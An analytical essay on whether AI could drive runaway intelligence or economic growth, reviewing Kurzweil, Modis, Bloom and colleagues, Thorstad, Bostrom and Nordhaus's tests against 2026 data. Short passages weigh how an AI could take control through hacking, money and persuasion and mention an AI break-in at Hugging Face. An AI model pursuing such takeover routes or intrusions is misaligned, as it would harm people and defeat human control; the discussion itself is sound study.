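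Fisher and Severini conclude that the S-curve deserves the same scrutiny as the exponential, because each side chooses a model and then interprets history through it. Kurzweil accepts that the curves level off, and says that he and Modis disagree only about how long this will take. The historian Henry Adams had already chosen such a model by 1909. Starting from the doubling of coal output, he predicted that year that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

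Fisher and Severini nevertheless place the heavier burden of proof on those who say AI is certain to transform society, who must show both that machine intelligence is feasible and that an old pattern of growth will continue. A skeptic need only doubt one of these claims. That seems fair for skeptics who only withhold belief, but Modis also claims that change is peaking now, so he needs evidence for the height of the ceiling, which his curve fits don't provide.

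### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil's main answer is that a series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose each computing technology improves a thousandfold over twenty years and then stalls. If a successor is always ready, computing power keeps doubling about every two years. If the next technology takes forty years to make the same gain, or improves only about thirtyfold in twenty years, the doubling time rises to four years.

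Modis replies that growth slows between one S-curve and the next. For instance, he expected a decade of rapid growth in Internet use to be followed by about a decade of slow growth. He also argues that the series of S-curves follows a larger S-curve. In his model, the smaller curves last longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter towards its end. According to Modis, when product generations last 30% as long as they did at their longest, the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. From the release dates of Microsoft's Windows, he estimated that its operating systems would be between 69% and 80% exhausted by 2012.

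This is nearly the reverse of his milestone argument, in which shorter waits mean faster change. The two arguments can be reconciled because he assumes that all milestones are equally important but that late product generations bring smaller and smaller improvements. To tell acceleration from exhaustion, one therefore has to measure how much each new technology adds as well as how quickly it replaces the old one.

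The four changes of technology in computing show that a series of S-curves can sustain an exponential for about a century, but not that engineers will always find another successor in time. Kurzweil thought they would, because each generation of technology provides better tools for designing the next, and he didn't expect the limits of matter and energy to constrain progress for a couple of centuries. But his equations assume that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. If each discovery takes more work than the last, c in his equation falls over time, and progress can slow long before it reaches any physical limit.

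## Moore's law and David Thorstad's argument from rising costs

Chip makers doubled the density of their chips about every two years for nearly half a century, but keeping up that pace took more and more researchers. The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated that by 2014 it took 18 times as many as in 1971. The philosopher David Thorstad later used this figure in a general argument against an intelligence explosion.

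Bloom and colleagues start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage growth that one researcher produces in a year. The research staff grew 18-fold while chip density grew no faster than before, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or about 7% a year. If it had stayed constant, a fixed staff could have kept density doubling forever, and 18 times the staff would have made density grow 18 times as fast.

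Because nobody has a head count of everyone who worked on chips, the economists added up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and divided each year's total by the average income of a college-educated man. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, even if some of it went on equipment. Research productivity falls sharply in every version of the calculation, by a factor of between 8 and 26 for the whole industry, depending on which budgets are counted and how, and by a factor of 347 for Intel alone.

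Research effort doubled about every ten years while density doubled every two, so each doubling of density took about 15% more researchers than the one before. Moore's law therefore depended on exponential growth in research effort, though at a slower rate than the growth in density.

### Farming and medicine

Chips could have been a special case, so Bloom and colleagues looked for other fields with good records of both results and effort. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year, while spending on better seeds grew much faster. The economists also estimated how quickly research gets harder as a field advances. The last column of the table uses those estimates to show how much more research a field needs to keep growing at the same rate once its output has doubled.

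| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Effort needed after output doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 1.15 times |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 150 times |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 80 times |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 110 times |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 6 times |
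| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 11 times |

The crop figures include only research on seeds. Adding research on pests and weeds makes the declines smaller, and for cotton it turns the decline into a small rise.

In medicine, drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. For cancer, the economists compared years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Published trials are a crude measure of effort, and the result depends on which papers are counted. From 1975 to 2006, research productivity fell by a factor of nearly five if only trials are counted, but by a factor of just 1.2 if every cancer paper is. Productivity also rose for about a decade before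 it fell, so ideas in a young field can get easier to find before they get harder.

One result in the table supports the case for runaway progress. Chips had by far the mildest diminishing returns of any field listed. Their research productivity still fell quickly because companies wanted better chips enough to keep multiplying the research effort, and so chips improved a great deal. Corn improved much less, but each gain reduced research productivity more.

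Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual reading of the figures for the whole economy. They followed the patents of all US firms for 45 years and found that patents per unit of research have risen. Firms whose patenting grows faster still have faster productivity growth, much as they did decades ago, but firms' average growth, after accounting for patents, has declined. On this evidence, researchers still produce as many ideas for the same effort, and growth has slowed for some other reason. However, a patent can cover a smaller idea than it used to. The result for chips also measures output in transistors, so it doesn't depend on how well patents measure ideas.

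### The hypothesis that Thorstad attacks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, after which humanity's fate will depend on them. He disputes only this runaway growth, and grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. Many other skeptics doubt that machines can be intelligent at all, or expect human-level AI to be very far off.

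This is a high standard, but Thorstad takes it from defenders of the hypothesis. Two of them require machines to be at least 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as people. The philosopher David Chalmers considered the possibility of a machine as far above the smartest human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse.

A singularity requires growth that is fast as well as sustained. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would still take about 20 years. In Nick Bostrom's model in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that a claim this strong needs equally strong evidence, and that nobody has produced it.

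### Five reasons for doubt

That demand for evidence is itself one of his reasons. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence, and he thinks the claim that intelligence will show sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth clearly qualifies. It is therefore not enough to show that such growth is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out. This seems right, but people can reasonably disagree about how low the starting probability should be. Someone who starts from the long acceleration in Roodman's record of world output will find runaway growth less extraordinary than someone who starts from the many growth processes that levelled off.

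Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface bite quickly, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. He adds an older set of drug figures to those of Bloom and colleagues. Companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and for less than one in the 2000s.

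Thorstad allows that machines would escape part of this problem, because human researchers spend longer and longer learning what is already known, and machines can hold all of it. But machines would also have fewer easy discoveries left to make. Even a mild decline in returns would add up over the many rounds of self-improvement that a thousandfold gain requires.

He also expects bottlenecks, and borrows an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of the work in a process can go s times faster and the rest can't speed up, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/s). Making the nine-tenths ten times faster makes the whole 5.3 times faster, and making it a thousand times faster gives only 9.9. In AI, the remaining tenth might be the building of chip factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make a thousand times faster.

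Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his example only supports the claim that a bottleneck would limit the speed-up. If a tenth of the process can't be sped up, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. AI research at ten times its present speed would still fit a decade's work into a year.

Physical and financial limits are another reason for doubt. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely makes chips overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Many of the forecasters Thorstad cites expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others think it is already over. But better software can get more out of the same chip, so these limits apply to only some of the improvements a self-improving AI would make.

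### Exponential computing and linear gains

His remaining reason is that capability grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistor count, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad doubts that anyone believes this, and asks anyone who does to explain what they mean by intelligence.

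Thorstad draws on better evidence from a second source. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects decades of records on what extra computing power achieved. Its chess data run from a 1957 program that played like a novice to the champions of 2019. On average, ten times the computing power went with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. That is about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster. In Go, the gain was 246 points.

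Weather forecasting shows the same pattern. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its three-day temperature forecasts were wrong by 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit on average in 1972 and by 3.0 degrees in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by about a third of a degree. Thompson and colleagues also found roughly linear gains in protein folding, though from only five systems, and in BP's search for offshore oil. BP's search did get harder as the company used up the easy sites. With the same computing power, the success rate of its exploratory wells would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year.

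Gains like these were affordable because computing kept getting cheaper. Thompson and colleagues expect that if Moore's law ends, each further step will cost several times as much as the last, and progress in many fields will slow.

Linear growth can still add up to a large gain. Chess programs improved by about 38 Elo points a year, with no explosion, and the best of them is now rated 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. The growth looks linear partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 242 points multiply the odds of winning by about four.

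Algorithms improved as well as hardware. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess strength to computing power, but they cite a test which found that a modern chess program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Better algorithms can therefore replace a great deal of hardware, and a self-improving AI would be trying to find them.

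Ed Felten had drawn a similar lesson from chess in a second post for CITP, in January 2018. He supposed that designing machines is like playing chess, so that a designer's output rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine a million times as intelligent as the first one would then make progress only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent, and growth would be barely faster than linear. Felten said nobody can know whether machine design works like this, but he found it very plausible from his knowledge of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. If it does, Good's word "unquestionably" is at least too strong.

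### Chalmers on Turing, Bostrom on Moore's law

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers restated Good's argument and identified the premise it depends on most. This premise, his *proportionality thesis*, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10% more intelligent again, and so on, the gains compound, and 73 generations produce a thousandfold increase. Chalmers thought that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors in a journal issue of replies focused on it.

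Chalmers's main evidence was Alan Turing, who was only a little better at design than the average person but helped to produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very start of the field, when all the easy discoveries were still available. The cancer figures rose early and fell later, which shows why such a point is a poor guide. He also thinks that Chalmers moves from intelligence to design ability without justification, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

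Like Good's argument, the thesis leaves open how long each generation takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become vertical unless the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero.

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as *optimization power*, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. Suppose a system with intelligence I works on its own design with an effort proportional to I. If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic.

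Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might copy a human brain in software and then quickly streamline the copy, feed a system the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason why any of them should lead to superintelligence. Today's language models have been trained on text on the scale of the Library of Congress and became much more capable, but this took several years. Bostrom also suggests that only one clever insight may be missing. Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

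The case for hyperbolic growth relies on past trends. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and past advances in software. Recalcitrance must then have fallen in proportion to 1/I. Thorstad answers that effort rose 18-fold and that intelligence did not double along with the hardware. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

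The 18-fold rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument much less than this suggests. Chip density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, so it grew about three-million-fold, as did the number of transistors that each year's progress added to a chip. This took 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher added about 165,000 times as many transistors per year as in 1971. By Bostrom's definition, the recalcitrance of hardware fell almost as fast as he said.

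Thorstad's conclusion follows only if intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware improves. If each doubling of transistor density raises intelligence by the same fixed amount, as extra computing did for chess ratings, then one more unit of intelligence took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, and recalcitrance was rising. His answer to Bostrom therefore depends almost entirely on the evidence from chess and weather forecasting, rather than on the number of chip researchers.

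### Faster dogs and exhausted fields

Two computer scientists had already made similar arguments. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh adapted an example from Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Speed alone doesn't add intelligence, he argues, so yearly gains in processor speed are no evidence of a coming intelligence explosion. This is a good reply to anyone who extrapolates from hardware alone, but it is weaker when applied to machines that can already do research, because a competent researcher who works ten times faster gets more done.

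Walsh put more weight on the difference between being good at a task and being able to get better at it. Deep learning, a method of training large neural networks that was then breaking records in speech recognition, had not improved itself, and people still had to find better algorithms by hand. He saw the same difference in humans, who learn particular skills easily but have barely learned how to learn faster. He still expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of that intelligence painfully themselves.

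Chollet (2012) applied the argument to science as a whole in *The Singularity is not coming*. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, and computers became enormously faster, yet he saw only steady progress. He wrote that nobody understood physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940.

He illustrated this with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty. Researchers work one after another, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that a fixed amount of effort allows. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. A self-improving AI would face the same decline. Its discoveries would speed up its work, but later ones would be worth less, until progress almost stopped.

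The result follows largely from the assumption that the field holds a fixed stock of discoveries. Chollet noted that with an unlimited stock, progress would be proportional to effort, and that a large stock could allow exponential progress for a while. He had no data on how much there is to discover about intelligence, and he told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog." In answer to the objection that new fields keep opening up, he assumed that new fields also become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy are consistent with that assumption.

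### More technology, more researchers

In every field that Bloom and colleagues studied, the researchers were people, and a better chip or strain of corn did not create more of them. Progress in AI would add researchers, because cheaper computing or more efficient software lets more artificial researchers run at once.

Suppose that artificial researchers do all the work on chips, and that each doubling of density doubles their number. On the chip figures, each doubling needs only 15% more research than the last, and twice as many researchers are there to do it. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes about fourteen months and the one after that about eight. All the doublings together, however many there are, would take less than five years. With no diminishing returns, they would take four. In this scenario, the 18-fold decline in research productivity would delay a runaway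 by months rather than prevent it.

If research returns match those of the US economy, progress slows instead. Each doubling multiplies the work needed for the next by eleven but only doubles the number of researchers, so the second doubling takes more than ten years and the third more than fifty. Whether a runaway happens depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Models of automated AI research express this comparison in a single equation. The chip example also ignores factories and experiments, which wouldn't speed up just because there were more researchers.

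The economy might do better than this calculation suggests, because greater output can pay for more machines as well as better ones. Thorstad cites Roodman and Davidson as defenders of explosive growth who admit that research productivity declines, but their models predict explosive growth despite the decline. He could fairly answer that he treated the growing difficulty of finding ideas as only one reason to ask for strong evidence, not as decisive.

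More researchers would help only if research is what holds growth back. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding many artificial geniuses would remedy falling productivity. But the geniuses might mostly produce more patents if Fort and colleagues are right that firms struggle to turn ideas into growth. That possibility is a stronger objection to an economic explosion than to an explosion in AI capability, since an AI company can use a better training method without waiting for the rest of the economy.

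*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* offers a different reply. It accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's arguments do little to challenge this claim. A tenfold gain in two years would fall far short of his threshold, but could still leave companies with systems they don't know how to test or contain.

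Thorstad argues that without an intelligence explosion, rival projects would have time to catch up with the leader and everyone else would have time to react, so it is harder to see how one AI could take control of the world. AI systems would also lack the almost magical powers that Bostrom gives them, so anyone predicting human extinction would have to explain how AI could cause it by ordinary means such as hacking, money and persuasion. Thorstad thinks nobody has yet done this in enough detail. But an AI system can do serious harm without threatening extinction, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

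### Thorstad's reasons after 2025 and 2026

Events since 2024 have weakened the burden-of-proof argument more than the others. When Thorstad's paper appeared, AI that did AI research was still largely hypothetical. Anthropic's research project with Claude agents has since changed that, and it also casts some doubt on Walsh's claim that machines don't improve the methods behind them. It takes less evidence to believe in a self-improvement loop that already partly exists. But it still needs to be shown that the loop would keep accelerating through a thousandfold gain, and a few successful research projects can't show that.

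The argument that capability lags behind hardware is also somewhat weaker now. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and wrote that none had done so. In 2025 the evaluation group METR proposed a candidate, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It had been growing exponentially for years. Thorstad could reasonably reply that a system that handles tasks twice as long isn't twice as intelligent, but he can no longer say that every available measure grows linearly.

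Bottlenecks look at least as important as they did in 2024. If the steps that Anthropic still left to people take up a tenth of the time in AI research, agents can make the whole process at most ten times faster, however good they become at the rest. OpenAI's goal of a fully autonomous researcher by 2028 would require automating those steps too, and whether it succeeds will be better evidence about bottlenecks than anything available in 2024. The physical limits on chips have changed little.

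The most important of these questions is whether ideas in AI are getting harder to find. Rapid progress doesn't rule this out, because chip density kept doubling every two years while research productivity fell 18-fold. To learn whether AI research is on a gentle slope like that of chips or a steep one like that of corn, someone has to divide the progress of 2025 and 2026 by the researchers, agents and computing power that went into it.

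## William Nordhaus's tests for runaway economic growth

If information technology were about to cause runaway economic growth, some sign of it should already appear in the national accounts. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what those signs would be and looked for them in US data. He set the threshold for a Singularity at economic growth of 20% a year, which would double the economy in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

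The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. Nordhaus argued that this decline alone implies nothing about the economy as a whole. Computation can't replace food, and most goods still take labour, energy and materials to make. The effect on the economy depends on how readily buyers and firms switch to whatever has become cheap.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how much people shift toward a good as it gets cheaper. When computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, people use about σ% more of it relative to everything else. If its relative price halves and σ is 1.25, relative use rises 2.4-fold and relative spending on computing rises by 19%. If σ is 0.5, relative use rises only 1.4-fold and relative spending falls by 29%. After ten halvings, computing is about a thousand times cheaper. If it started at 2% of all spending,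 it now accounts for about 10% in the first case and 0.06% in the second. A fast-improving good therefore takes over the economy only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the good's share of spending shrinks as it improves.

### Two routes to faster growth

On the demand side, growth could accelerate if consumers spent a growing share of their money in the sectors that improve fastest. The economist William Baumol had warned of the opposite, that spending would drift towards sectors where productivity hardly grows. In Nordhaus's example, computers made up 2% of consumption in 2000 and got 10% cheaper each year. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25, their share reaches 2.6% after a decade, close to what happened, and annual consumption growth rises by only 0.06 percentage points. Even if information eventually took all spending, growth would rise only to that sector's own rate, which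 in the example is 10% a year, half of Nordhaus's threshold.

The supply side can produce runaway growth. Output comes from labour L and information capital K, and technology A makes each unit of capital more productive, so Y = F(AK, L). If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, is above 1, firms replace labour with capital until capital does nearly all the work. Output is then roughly proportional to AK, and people reinvest part of it in more capital.

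Suppose that at this stage a unit of capital yields 0.25 units of output a year, people reinvest a fifth of output, capital doesn't wear out, and A improves by 10% a year. Capital then grows by 5% a year and output by about 15%. After about seven years, each unit of capital yields 0.5 units, so capital grows by 10% a year and output by 20%. After another seven years, capital grows by 20% and output by 30%. The growth rate keeps rising, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, but it never becomes infinite at a definite date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus's tests do not distinguish this case from a finite-time singularity.

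Nordhaus also simulated the whole transition, with a fixed labour force, σ at 1.25 and the same 10% improvement. Growth passes 20% a year about when capital's share of income passes 80%, and it "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. In year 80, wages grow by 200% a year, although labour's share of income is close to zero.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on the 2015 paper, points out that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Machines in the simulation don't design better machines, as they do in Good's scenario. Growth accelerates because capital can replace workers and people can produce more capital. If AI also sped up its own improvement, the rate of innovation would rise above 10% and the economy would take off sooner.

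This is a problem for anyone who expects fully capable machines but no runaway growth. The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon held that view in 1965. He believed computers would be able to do anything a person can, but productivity would keep rising without accelerating much. Nordhaus thought that if Simon was right about computers, productivity would probably accelerate a great deal. To defend Simon's view, a skeptic has to name a necessary input that machines can't replace or can't make cheaply. Nordhaus doubted it would be energy or materials, since the energy needed per computation had fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the first electronic computers. He gave more weight to the variety of human work, which includes changing flat tires and reading bedtime stories to children.

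Estimates of σ between labour and capital for the whole US economy are too close to 1 to show which case applies, and σ might also change. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), workers and machines can complement each other at today's level of automation, which would rule out a runaway under Nordhaus's test. But as firms accumulate data and capital, machines take over more tasks and output can still become infinite in a finite time, so a low σ today is only limited reassurance.

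### Seven tests, two passes

Nordhaus derived one test from the demand side and six from the supply side. In the table, productivity means multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

| Test | What a runaway predicts | US data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer spending | Shifts to goods that get cheaper | 89 categories, 1929–2012: shifted slightly to goods that got dearer | Failed |
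| Productivity | Grows faster and faster | Grew 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, slowing slightly | Failed |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose by nearly half a point a year after 2000 | Passed |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Failed |
| Capital relative to output | Rises very quickly | Fell 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | Failed |
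| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Passed |
| Real wages | Grow faster and faster | Grew 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Failed |

Even the two tests that were passed suggest that a Singularity is far away. Rising at 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level, and the share of computers and other information equipment had fallen since 1990. Nordhaus concluded from these trends that growth of 20% a year was at least 100 years away. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports the same estimate from the 2021 version of his paper.

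Nordhaus got these dates by extending straight lines, a method he himself called primitive. A runaway accelerates by definition, so a straight line is bound to predict it too late. A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that he used fairly little data from a short period and a model with very strong assumptions, compared with long-run fits such as Roodman's.

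Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, complained that the statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology. If better software helps an airline fill its planes, the gain appears in the airline's output even when nobody measures the software properly. Consumers' purchases of the technology came to about 2.5% of GDP, and he supposed that the statistics understate productivity growth there by as much as 10% a year. He put the effect on the whole economy at 0.025 percentage points a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points. An understatement of that size is large compared with productivity growth of 1.3%, but tiny compared with growth of 20%.

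### The same tests in 2026

Nordhaus wanted others to keep rerunning his tests and tracking the results. US output grew at an annual rate of 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) gives 4.3% for the third quarter, which is strong but only about a fifth of the threshold for runaway growth.

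AI certainly contributed to the growth. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported first estimates that business investment grew at a 12.7% annual rate and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%. But building a data center counts as output whether or not its computers ever make anyone more productive.

Productivity growth is the better test, and it looks ordinary. In the third quarter, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but only matches the average since 1947. The quarterly rate was 3.6%, and the revision due on December 8 may well raise it, since the GDP estimate has already been revised upward.

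Economists disagree about whether AI contributed to the pickup in productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argues that new technologies depress measured productivity while firms reorganize, then raise it, and that the United States has now entered the "harvest phase." He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. The official figure is now 2.3%, down from 3.2% in 2024. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

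CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the pickup in productivity to 2009, when firms cut hours faster than output, and contrasts it with the late 1990s, when output grew by about 5% a year. The match with 2009 isn't exact, because hours have risen slightly since 2019. But output has grown by only 2.7% a year, so there is no sign of a boom like the one in the late 1990s either.

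Labour's share of income has fallen, as it would in a runaway. It reached 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947, leaving 47% for capital and everything else. At the rate Nordhaus used, this remainder would take another 70 years to reach 80%, again close to 2100. He warned that nobody fully understood why capital's share was rising, and the rise began long before language models were in use.

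Wages and the price of capital goods have not followed the prediction. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year, close to the rate that failed the test in 2015. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. AI companies want chips faster than factories can make them, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad expected. The shortage may be temporary, but capital is unlikely to take over the economy cheaply while its key component is getting more expensive.

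The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) tracks twelve indicators. Five cover three of the tests from the 2021 version, and the lab added the other seven, which include interest rates and energy use. On July 1 the lab rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation, two as strong evidence, and none as decisive. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of business capital made up of software and research, both closely related to the tests that passed in 2015.

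To rate each indicator, the lab fits a statistical model to its data up to 2019, then simulates what would have followed if the trend had gone flat at its 2010 level. An indicator counts as "strong" evidence when it beats 95% of those simulations. A steady rise that began before modern AI can therefore be rated strong without speeding up, and the lab describes both indicators as continuing their historical trends.

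The lab also dropped the test of capital relative to output. If machines do nearly all the work, each unit of capital should produce more and more, so the ratio might well fall. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore weak evidence against runaway growth.

### Would a runaway show up in time?

Even if all these figures stayed normal, that would be weak evidence against a runaway inside an AI laboratory such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A sector that makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles its output every year adds 0.1 percentage points to economic growth in the first year, 1.6 in the fifth and about ten in the eighth. Ordinary variation in the rest of the economy could hide even the fifth-year gain. And if a laboratory keeps its best systems for its own research, its early gains might not appear in sales.

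When it announced its indicators, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) warned that standard statistics can miss real shifts or record them long after they occur. Its director, Brynjolfsson, says "we are flying blind." Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don’t*, reports the economist Michael Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the data.

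That is plausible for free services and better medical advice, but much less so for runaway growth that transforms society at large. An economy that doubled every four years would need many more power stations, factories and machines, which people can count without working out how to price an app. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found energy use growing at about its usual rate, with a slight uptick in electricity generation. The lag can explain why growth hasn't visibly accelerated for some years, but not indefinitely, and it doesn't support the claim that the wider world has already passed through a Singularity.

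Some figures should also move early, because they depend on what people expect. Anyone who expected to be far richer soon would have little reason to save, so lenders would demand higher interest. The lab's reading of real interest rates moved from neutral in June to mild evidence in July. The National Memo reports that the ten-year Treasury rate rose by about a percentage point in a year. Investors may just expect tighter policy from the Federal Reserve, though many people blame AI spending for the rise.

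Investment is a clearer sign of expectations. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expect roughly double that for 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. That would be a very large gain, but a single gain of that size is far from runaway growth, and the firms could be wrong.

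The lag argument would be easier to test with a dated forecast, such as the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP then grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If labour's share fell that far in four years, it would be falling about eight times as fast as in the trend Nordhaus extrapolated, and quarterly statistics would show the decline well before 2030.

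## When AI does AI research: feedback against diminishing returns

Runaway progress could begin inside an AI laboratory well before it showed up in national statistics, so some economists have modelled the research itself. Most of them adapt a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, who later helped to measure the rising research effort needed to sustain Moore's law. In the adapted version, a growing supply of artificial researchers speeds up progress, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

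### The research equation

The model has one equation:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency. If A doubles, developers can reach the same capability with half the *compute* (computing power). L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed staff, this rate falls as A grows whenever β is above zero. If β is 0.5, for example, the rate halves each time A quadruples.

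Now suppose AI supplies all the labour while the stock of chips stays the same. More efficient software lets those chips run more artificial researchers, so L = CA, where C is the compute available. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When A doubles, so does the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, growth in the model keeps speeding up and A becomes infinite at a finite date. The *returns parameter*, r, is λ/β, so this happens when r is above 1.

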